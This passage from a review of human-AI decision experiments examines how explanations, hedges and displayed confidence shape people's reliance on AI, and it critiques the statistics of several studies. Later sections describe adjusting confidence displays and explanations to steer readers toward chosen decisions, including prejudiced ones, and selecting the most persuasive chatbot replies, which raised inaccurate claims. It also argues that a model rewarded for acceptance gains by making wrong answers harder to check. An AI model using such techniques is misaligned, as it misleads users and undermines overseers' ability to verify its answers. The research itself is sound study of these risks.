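Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and the reader thinks the AI is right 80% of the time. Checking is worth 20 cents. Without an explanation, the only way to check is to do the task, and if that takes 30 cents' worth of effort, the reader accepts the answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts the effort to 10 cents makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes as much effort to check as the task itself changes nothing. If the task is easy and takes 15 cents' worth of effort, the reader checks with or without an explanation. If the reward rises to $2, checking is worth 40 cents, so the reader checks even the 30-cent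 task without an explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. There were five studies. (Their separate counts add up to more than 731, presumably because some participants' data served in more than one.)

| What varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze | 340 | Explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes and reduced it on harder ones |
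| Difficulty of the explanation (two studies) | 340 and 286 | The easier the explanation was to follow, the more it reduced overreliance |
| Payment for a correct answer | 114 | Higher payment reduced overreliance |
| Difficulty of both, with a measure of what explanations were worth to people in money | 76 | People valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the task was harder |

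On this account, earlier experiments found no benefit because the explanations were about as hard to check as the tasks were to do. Reading a written justification takes about as much effort as reading the passage in a reading-comprehension task. Estimating the calories in each ingredient an AI lists and adding them up is no easier than estimating the calories in a photographed meal directly. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos compares this to a professor explaining something complicated in a complicated way.

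On this account, an explanation that is hard to check should leave overreliance about where it was, but Bansal and colleagues found that their explanations increased it. The effort of checking can't account for this increase by itself, since readers could have ignored the explanation and been no worse off. Readers probably also treat the presence of reasons as a sign that the AI is reliable. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention earlier work to this effect but leave trust out of their experiments.

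Greater trust means a higher q in the inequality. If an explanation raises the reader's estimate of the AI's reliability from 80% to 95%, checking is worth only 5 cents, and the reader skips even the 10-cent check. An explanation can therefore be easy to check and still increase overreliance by making the check seem unnecessary.

Mazes are also a favourable case for explanations, because finding a way through a large maze takes time, but anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. Few chatbot explanations of medical, legal or scientific answers allow such a quick and conclusive check. The study of payment is encouraging for decisions that matter to the person making them, but less so for raters who earn the same amount whether or not they catch an error.

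### What readers like and what helps them

Developers often judge explanations by asking people what they think of them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested this shortcut and another, having people predict the AI's answer instead of making the decision themselves. Neither people's ratings nor their success at predicting the AI's answers showed how well they would make real decisions with its help. The decisions were about nutrition, and the AI was far more accurate than the people. Bansal and colleagues list accuracies of 46% for people alone, 75% for the AI and 74% for the two together.

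A second study from the same group, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept advice, such as a delay before the explanation appears. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations but also on right ones. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

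*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports a similar trade-off between the two kinds of reliance. Several interventions reduced overreliance on a language model's advice but did not make reliance more appropriate.

Forcing functions also helped some people more than others. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, those who benefited most already tended to enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The article also quotes the view that people usually abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, even if the effort would improve their decisions. A company that chose explanation designs by user ratings or return visits would therefore tend to drop the ones that best protect users from errors.

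In an experiment that Palod and colleagues ran with high school graduates, some participants read the AI's full reasoning trace. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and 35.6% when they said it hadn't. Their verdicts were correct 55.8% of the time in the first case and 66.7% in the second. A reward for helpfulness ratings would therefore have favoured the cases in which participants judged less accurately.

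Participants gave their verdict before they rated the explanation, so these figures don't show that a satisfying trace misled anyone. Someone who has just accepted an answer may be more inclined to call the reasoning helpful. The pattern was the opposite for the two-sided explanations in the same experiment, where 64.0% of verdicts were correct when readers found the explanation helpful and 50.9% when they didn't. Whether higher ratings accompany more accurate verdicts seems to depend on the format, so developers can't assume this relationship holds for a new format without testing it.

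### Reasoning traces and written arguments

Palod and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the explanation by choosing people who could follow it but couldn't solve the problem. They took physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited participants online. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the team drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

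Participants saw the answer alone or with one of four explanations: the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, a summary of the trace by another model, a one-sided argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. Discrimination is the difference between the first two columns of figures, and "false trust" is again the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | "False trust" |
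|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |

The table doesn't support the paper's main claim, that traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing and only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers of the full trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation, but accepted far more of the right ones. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided group did. The summary also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though by smaller margins than the two-sided format, which the paper describes as the only one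 to do both.

By the paper's own measure, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, although the paper states that traces and one-sided arguments "significantly increased" it. A footnote attributes the high baseline to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But all five groups came from the same pool, so limited knowledge doesn't explain why this group had the highest figure.

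The results section gives no significance test or confidence interval. Each group made about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. By a rough calculation that treats all the judgments as independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 or 14 points for a difference in acceptance between two groups, and about 19 or 20 for a difference in discrimination.

Every format's effect on the acceptance of wrong answers was well within the margin of error. The one-sided argument raised acceptance by 3.8 points, and the two-sided arguments lowered it by 7.3. The two-sided group's 14.6-point advantage in discrimination over the answer-only group was also within the margin. Only two differences from the answer-only group exceeded it, both barely: readers of the full trace accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers, and readers of the one-sided argument accepted 13.6 points more.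 The best-supported finding is therefore that these two formats helped people recognise right answers, which is close to the reverse of the headline. Even that is doubtful, because each person made several judgments, which makes the true margins wider, and because five groups allow many comparisons.

The paper reports 25 participants per group, but the percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups match 96 judgments of right answers and 96 of wrong ones per group, or 24 people. If each group had 24 people, each accepted 110 answers, but the two-sided group accepted seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones. The evidence for two-sided explanations in this experiment is fragile because it depends on those 14 judgments.

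Two-sided explanations may also have outperformed one-sided ones partly because they could be longer. One-sided arguments had a limit of 250 words, while two-sided ones had a limit of 250 words per side. In the paper's sample problem, an integral that the AI had solved correctly, the case against the answer listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as mishandling a substitution, but didn't identify any in the solution. Readers may have recognised such objections as weak, which would help them judge answers if objections to wrong answers tended to be more specific. Testing that would require comparing the objections to right and wrong answers.

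Palod and colleagues also recommend two-sided explanations for people who are unsure whether they can solve a problem. Among participants who thought they might solve it given more time, the two-sided group had the best accuracy, 64.0% compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. But among participants who said they couldn't solve the problem, the full trace did slightly better than the two-sided arguments, with 58.9% of verdicts correct compared with 56.7%. These subgroups are even smaller, and participants sorted themselves into them.

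### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that is closer to the decisions organisations make with AI than studies using crowd workers or exam problems. It used real applications to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals and made 3,002 decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community volunteers, and the proposals came from a 2024 competition on health equity. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

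Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it advised rejection. People followed its rationales more readily when they were more persuasive and more consistent across criteria. The rationales didn't improve the quality of decisions compared with unexplained recommendations. Lane and colleagues also report some evidence that the rationales led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

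The team's reported results on decision quality changed between versions. In the 2025 conference paper, both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. In the 2026 version, which Wright (2026) quotes at length in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions. The number of evaluators and the setting are the same, so the change probably comes from the analysis. In both versions, the rationales increased compliance without making decisions better than the recommendations alone did.

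The overall increase in compliance may be modest. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 version, reports agreement of roughly 75% in both AI groups. Evaluators without AI never saw the recommendations, but their decisions matched them 54% of the time, so most of the rise in agreement came from the recommendation itself. The rationales seem to have mattered mainly when the AI advised rejection. In those cases, they led people to pass fewer weak proposals but reject substantially more good ones.

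This looks more like a shift in how readily people reject proposals than a loss of their ability to tell good ones from bad. For a competition looking for unusual ideas, rejecting a good proposal may be worse than spending an hour on a bad one. According to Okoone, the researchers suggest the same caution could be useful in checking for fraud or regulatory breaches.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), has details that fit the account based on how much effort checking takes. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed recommendations with rationales 12 points more often than recommendations without them. On objective criteria, which evaluators can check against the proposal, mouse tracking showed that people who engaged more deeply with the AI's reasons for rejection overruled it more often, especially when they had a rationale to read.

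The 2026 version emphasises the opposite effect, that rationales stop people from verifying and correctly overruling a recommendation. Both findings can be true if rationales give careful readers something to check but lead hurried readers to accept the recommendation without checking it. The mouse-tracking result is only a correlation, so it may be that people who already doubted a recommendation spent longer on it.

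"Correct" here also means something weaker than in a maze or an exam, because the standard was the judgment of four human experts and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. The experiment may also have been smaller than planned. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, lists what appears to be the same experiment with about 400 planned participants.

Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay participants assessed images of skin lesions with different kinds of AI assistance. The study concluded that adding an explanation to the AI's prediction can do more harm than good in some situations.

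### Typical explanations and selected ones

Each of these experiments estimates the effect of a typical explanation, but training for approval would favour unusually convincing ones. Suppose a model can write many explanations for the same wrong answer. On average they don't change how often readers accept it, but their individual effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An experiment that shows each reader a random explanation would find no effect. A developer who could identify and keep the most convincing of 16 would raise acceptance by about 18 points on average. The potential for persuasion therefore depends on how much explanations vary, which none of these experiments was designed to measure.

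Selecting for convincing explanations could also help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, if the explanations that most increase acceptance of right answers do little to increase acceptance of wrong ones. Comparing readers who see an explanation with readers who don't can't show whether this happens, because it depends on which features make one explanation more convincing than another.

The language-model explanations were also shaped by some pressure to persuade. Developers had already trained GPT-4 and the DeepSeek models on general preferences, and Palod and colleagues suspect that this training made the one-sided arguments convincing. Their experiment can't test the idea because no group read arguments from a model without such training. The instructions added to the pressure, since the model that wrote the one-sided arguments had to explain why an answer was correct even when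 that answer was wrong.

The most important difference is that training can change how hard an explanation is to check, along with everything else in the text. Vasconcelos and colleagues set the difficulty of their explanations themselves, and their simulated AI could not respond by making them harder to follow. In the invented example, a reader who values checking at 20 cents will catch a wrong answer if the check costs 10 cents and accept it if the check costs 30. A model rewarded for acceptance would get more reward by making its wrong answers harder to check, even if nobody intended that result.

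## Experiments on how people respond to stated confidence

Stated confidence takes less effort to use than an explanation because readers only have to notice a number or phrase and decide how much weight to give it. In experiments, people respond to stated confidence, often strongly, but their decisions don't always improve.

### When a score can improve a decision

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They practised on 20 cases with feedback, then judged 40 more. For each case, they made their own prediction before choosing whether to keep it or use the model's. Half also saw the model's confidence, given as how many times out of ten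 it was right about similar people. The team had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

The confidence scores affected people's choices in the intended way. Without scores, participants switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. With scores, they switched more often when the model's confidence was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%. But their final predictions were no more accurate than without scores.

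Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and the model did better at every level of confidence. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so participants who relied on their own judgment when the model's confidence was low did no better than the model. When its confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already.

A little probability shows why a score alone may not help. When there are only two possible answers, a calibrated model's confidence in the one it recommends is never below 50%. Someone who knows nothing that the model doesn't should therefore always follow its recommendation, whether the score is 55% or 95%. The score becomes useful when the person has independent evidence. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the two disagree and the model's confidence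 is c, the odds that the model is right are

c/(1 − c) × 0.3/0.7.

When the model states 60% confidence, it has a 39% chance of being right, so the person should keep their own answer. When it states 90%, it has a 79% chance, so they should switch to the model's.

Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their experiment was only a weak test of it. Half of the participants knew that their model didn't use marital status, the most important of the eight facts they were given. This didn't significantly change how much seeing scores helped. But leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so people probably gained little by knowing it. With 36 people who saw scores and 36 who didn't, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

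In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. They expected an uncertain prediction to produce an ambivalent chart that would make people wary. But the nine people who saw these charts switched about equally often at every level of confidence.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Chatbots don't usually display a confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text how far to trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers do this. The researchers used the probability a model assigned to its answer as a measure of its confidence. Participants read only the explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions,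 and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%, and the participants' estimates scored 59% or 60%. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject judged no better than others.

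In a second experiment, the team prompted the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure, and to write explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident in an answer when the model sounded surer, and also when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 54% for the long versions and 57% for the single sentences). Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer longer explanations, so a model trained for approval could win more of it by writing more.

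The models had worded these explanations as instructed, so the wording didn't depend on how confident they were. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the judgments for which the wording happened to match the model's probability. In this subset, participants were better at estimating accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment involved no training, and nobody used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence, although UC Irvine (2025) reports in its announcement of the study that developers can train language models to word explanations this way.

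Even matched wording didn't improve participants' own answers to the exam questions. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income experiment, warning people that an answer might be wrong helped little when they had no better answer.

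### Hedges as a reason to check

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked, since people outside the laboratory can look up an answer they doubt. Some worked without AI. The others saw answers that the team had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot responses and presented as coming from an invented search engine. Half of these answers were wrong. The team also hedged a random half of the answers for some participants, using first-person hedges for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and general ones for another ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

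The table gives the share of participants' final answers that matched the AI's. For the group without AI, this is how often people reached the AI's answer on their own. The last column comes from a separate statistical model, so it doesn't exactly match the others.

| What participants saw | Same answer when AI right | Same answer when AI wrong | Discrimination | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
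| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly raised people's overall accuracy, mostly because people followed fewer wrong answers. The AI was as likely to hedge a right answer as a wrong one, so the hedges probably helped by giving people a reason to check. Participants in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34% of questions when the AI's answer was hedged and 23% when it wasn't. People without AI reported searching for 93% of questions and were the most accurate, while those who saw AI answers without hedges reported searching for 19%.

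Random hedges would be less useful with a more reliable AI. Among participants who saw general hedges, a hedge raised accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 12 when the AI was right. By those figures, random hedging would lower participants' overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. A reliable AI therefore needs to hedge mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

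General hedges had no significant effect on overall agreement or accuracy, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly on either measure. In the group that saw general hedges, agreement was 14 points lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, while in the first-person group it was only 6 points lower. The larger overall effect of first-person hedges seems to have come partly from greater suspicion of the whole system, since people in that group also followed fewer of its unhedged wrong answers.

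The wordings differed most clearly in people's willingness to use the system again. On a five-point scale, this averaged 2.91 with first-person hedges, 3.36 with general hedges and 3.25 with none. A developer who chose the wording users preferred would therefore have rejected the one that helped them most.

A model can persuade people as well by leaving out hedges as by claiming certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities with only the first words of an AI's answer. Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on confident openings such as "I'm certain it's…" nearly 90% of the time, on plain ones such as "The answer is…" about as often, and on hedged ones only about 10% of the time. Participants had only the wording to judge by, which helps explain why the effect was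 much larger than in the medical experiment.

Both Zhou and colleagues and Kim and colleagues tested participants in the United States, in English. Zhou and colleagues point out that people use hedges very differently across languages and cultures, so a translated phrase may not have the same effect as the original.

### Displays tuned to the reader

If people misread calibrated confidence, developers could adjust the confidence they display to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), using four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities in photographs, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. Participants marked an answer and their confidence on a slider, saw advice on the same scale and could then change their answer. The researchers presented the advice as coming from an AI, but it was the average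 response of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated.

The researchers used nearly 8,000 of these responses to train a two-part model of human behaviour. One part predicted whether a person would change their answer after seeing the advice, and the other predicted by how much. The team then replaced the advice's true confidence, p, with

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αa + β)), where a = ln(p/(1 − p)).

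Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. If both are 1, a true confidence of 55% is displayed as 77%, and 90% as 96%. The recommended answer stays the same. An algorithm chose the values of α and β that the behaviour model predicted would bring people's final answers closest to the truth. These values greatly exaggerated the confidence of uncertain advice.

The team then recruited 50 new American participants per task and showed some of them the altered confidence and the rest the original. Accuracy rose with the altered display on nearly every task. Among British participants, who did two of the tasks, it rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the team combined the results from both countries.

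People had been underusing good advice. In the original data, advice that was 90% accurate raised their accuracy on the paintings only from 63.7% to 75.5%. A display that pushes people towards advice that is usually right makes them more accurate overall, as a persuasive explanation does. Consistent with this, the altered display helped most on the tasks with the most accurate advice.

For other readers, the same method would probably lower the displayed confidence. The participants in the medical experiment, for example, agreed with the unhedged AI 81% of the time, although it was right only half the time. A display tuned to one group and task could therefore mislead a different group, or people doing a different task. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their altered advice can mislead users and that the method is currently unsuitable for practical use.

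Rewarding an AI for the quality of people's decisions can conflict with having it give them accurate probabilities. A patient told that a diagnosis is 77% likely, when the true figure is 55%, may be more inclined to follow good advice, but may also skip a worthwhile second opinion. If patients learned how the number was adjusted, they could work out the true probability, and the adjustment might no longer mislead them or improve their decisions.

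The same algorithm would maximise agreement with the AI if a developer changed the target from the truth to the AI's recommended answer, and it would maximise sales if the target were the product a company wanted to sell. The behaviour model would work equally well for accuracy, agreement and sales.

To tell the helpful version from the manipulative one, an auditor would need to compare people's decisions with and without the altered display, including how often they accepted wrong answers. A calibration check wouldn't distinguish the two versions because both would fail it, and a proper scoring rule would penalise both.

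### After people discover that a display is wrong

Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual questions and assumed that participants' behaviour wouldn't change over time. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when people can learn from experience. They ran three versions of the capital-cities game, each with 25 new participants, who played 50 rounds and received feedback after every decision. Participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and scored nothing for looking the answer up.

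In the calibrated version, the AI sounded confident when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. Participants learned this quickly and made the right choice 97% of the time. In the first 20 rounds, the overconfident version gave five wrong answers confidently, and the underconfident version hedged five right answers. In both, the wording was reliable for the last 30 rounds.

| Version | Right choices, rounds 1–20 | Right choices, rounds 21–50 |
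|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Zhou and colleagues say that people in the overconfident version relied too much on confident answers during the first 20 rounds, following 81% of them when only 66% were right. But a confident answer was twice as likely to be right as wrong, so the best strategy based on wording alone was to follow every one. That would have given the right choice in 15 of the 20 rounds, which is about what participants achieved.

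More importantly, performance stayed lower after the wording became reliable. Participants in the overconfident version relied on 9% of hedged answers, all of which were wrong. If half of the later answers were hedged, as the design implies, this accounts for only about 4.5 of the 14 points by which they fell short of perfect choices. They must have lost the rest by looking up confident answers that were right. So most of the lasting harm probably came from participants distrusting confidence that had become justified.

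The scoring may have contributed to the difference between the two versions. Participants lost a point for trusting an overconfident answer but only missed gaining one for ignoring an underconfident answer, so overconfidence hurt them more. The groups were also small, and the team excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who were confused by the wording. However, Zhou and colleagues note that Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) found a similar lasting effect with numerical confidence.

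These participants discovered the AI's overconfidence because they received feedback after every round. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical or legal question may not find out for months, if ever, whether the answer was right. Until then, they have little reason to trust an overconfident system less than a calibrated one.

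## Experiments that optimize explanations for a chosen effect on readers

Vodrahalli and colleagues learned how people responded to a displayed confidence level, then improved their decisions by adjusting it. An explanation has far more to adjust than a single number. Several teams have optimised explanations or arguments to produce a chosen effect on readers, ranging from prejudiced decisions to correct ones.

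### Feature explanations fitted to a model of the reader

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) gave people advice from ordinary classifiers on four tasks: judging whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 62% for reoffending to 86% for toxicity. Each recommendation came with a LIME or SHAP explanation that scored each feature or word.

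The researchers first collected decisions from 272 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, each of whom judged 15 cases. Some participants saw explanations with randomly hidden or exaggerated features, which helped show how people react when an explanation changes. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It correctly predicted between 65% and 79% of new decisions, depending on the task.

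Li and Yin then chose a target decision for each case and used an algorithm to search for an explanation that the network predicted would lead people to that decision. The AI's recommendation stayed the same, and the scores in the explanation still had to sum to a total that supported it.

Many different explanations can satisfy that rule. For example, if the AI recommends "earns more than $50,000", one explanation might show +0.9 for the person's occupation and nothing against the recommendation, while another might show +0.9 for occupation and −0.8 for short working hours. Both support the recommendation, but the second gives the reader a reason to doubt it. The search did not use the classifier, so the explanations contained no information about how the classifier had reached its recommendation.

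In the adversarial test, the explanations pushed participants toward target conclusions based on group membership, such as that men but not women earned more than $50,000, and that black but not white defendants would reoffend. The 310 people who saw these explanations received the same recommendations as the 603 who saw ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations.

Li and Yin measured unfairness as the gap between groups in false positives and in false negatives. In the reoffending task, a false positive is a prediction that someone would reoffend when they did not. The adjusted explanations significantly widened the false-positive gap for income and reoffending, and the false-negative gap for biased text. For toxicity, the false-positive result was only marginal (p < 0.1). Three of the eight results (two measures on each of four tasks) were significant at the usual 5% level. This is good evidence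 that explanations can steer people, but the effect is less consistent than the paper's claim that people are "easily influenced" suggests.

In the benign test, the target was the answer from a method that combines people's unaided judgments with the AI's. This combined answer was generally more accurate than either alone. The 276 people who saw these explanations made significantly more accurate decisions about income, reoffending and biased text than people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations. Accuracy did not improve significantly for toxicity, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. The researchers used the same behaviour models and search in both tests and changed only the target.

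Shu and colleagues object that this approach selects for a particular response without helping people understand the case. The objection seems fair, because participants who did better had in effect received the combined method's answer indirectly, through explanations that made them more or less willing to follow the AI. Showing them that answer openly might have helped just as much, but no group was shown it that way.

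Participants gave no sign of noticing anything wrong in either test. They rated the adjusted explanations about as highly as LIME and SHAP for transparency, usefulness, comprehensibility and other qualities, and reported similar trust in the AI. But each person saw only one kind of explanation, and the survey did not ask whether anything looked suspicious. The ratings show that the adjusted explanations looked ordinary to people who had no reason to examine them. It isn't clear how many people would have noticed the adjustments if they had been warned or shown a genuine explanation for comparison.

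Another weakness of the analysis is that it adjusted for participants' trust in the AI, which they reported after seeing the explanations. If the explanations worked partly by changing trust, the adjustment could have hidden some of their effect.

Anyone who controls an explanation display and has records of how people respond to it could use this approach to steer decisions without changing the AI itself. Li and Yin did not try to increase agreement with the AI, but according to Shu and colleagues, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) had earlier used a model of the user to choose explanations likely to lead people to follow the AI's advice.

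### Asking a model to be persuasive

A language model can write a persuasive explanation on request, without any data on how readers respond. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. GPT-4o predicted from short profiles whether a person's income was above a threshold, or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. It was right about three-quarters of the time for incomes and two-thirds for students.

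The 320 participants saw the prediction either alone or with an explanation. The prompt for the neutral version was a plain request for an explanation, while the persuasive prompt specified "a persuasive style" and the extreme prompt specified "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One extreme explanation described a 28-year-old manager as wielding "her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

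Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that as the explanations became more persuasive, people would follow the AI more often and make less accurate decisions. They also predicted worse calibration, meaning that people's confidence in their own decisions would less reliably indicate whether they were right.

Contrary to that pattern, only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance over the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with the persuasive version was not significant, and reliance declined again with the extreme version. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 after each decision, and the researchers found no evidence that the explanations changed how closely those ratings tracked accuracy.

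In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance occurred in cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why accuracy barely changed. Fewer participants outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive or extreme explanations (37 of 160) than in the other two conditions (49 of 160). The paper reports no significant difference in these proportions, so this is at most a hint that persuasive writing made people worse at catching errors.

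The experiment is a poor guide to how persuasive explanations can become. The three styles differed on automatic measures of persuasive language, but nobody had tested them on readers and kept what worked. Participants also learned the right answer after every case, so they could see how often the AI was wrong. The most useful finding may be that a plain explanation increased reliance more than propaganda did. A developer who wanted to persuade people would do better to measure how they respond to explanations than to ask a model for persuasive prose.

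### Selecting the replies that change minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected those measurements in three experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the model usually argued for that position. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

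The team trained models for persuasion in two ways. In the first, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the second, a reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This is best-of-N selection using predicted persuasion instead of predicted approval.

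The table compares these methods with a prompt that told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and with an update OpenAI made to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. The last column gives the change in the percentage of claims that were accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
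| Selecting replies by predicted persuasion | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Prompting for facts and evidence | +2.29 points | −10 to −16 points for the most persuasive models |
| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

The first two rows come from open-source Llama models. Selection raised the persuasive effect of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. For models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, selection added an average of only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are more alike, so the reward model has less variation to select from. If so, selection adds less persuasion when a model's explanations vary less.

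The most persuasive models and prompts tended to produce the most checkable claims. Across prompts, the team estimated that each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point rise in persuasion. But selection by the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models, which would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must also have selected for other qualities, such as the choice or presentation of arguments.

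False claims do not seem to have persuaded people more than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. They therefore think inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of persuasion than its cause.

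This is only mildly reassuring, because if people respond to the amount of evidence and cannot tell which parts are false, nothing in training for persuasion keeps the evidence accurate. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

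A language model with web search made most of these accuracy judgments. On a sample, its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). A more basic limitation is that political positions can't be scored as right or wrong, so the study can show how the accuracy of the supporting claims changed, but not whether people became worse at telling right conclusions from wrong ones.

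The GPT-4o update had the largest persuasive effect in the table, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed or whether the company was trying to make the model more persuasive. Ordinary training may produce models that mislead people without anyone intending it, but comparing two finished products can't establish what caused the effect.

### Persuasion as the only reward

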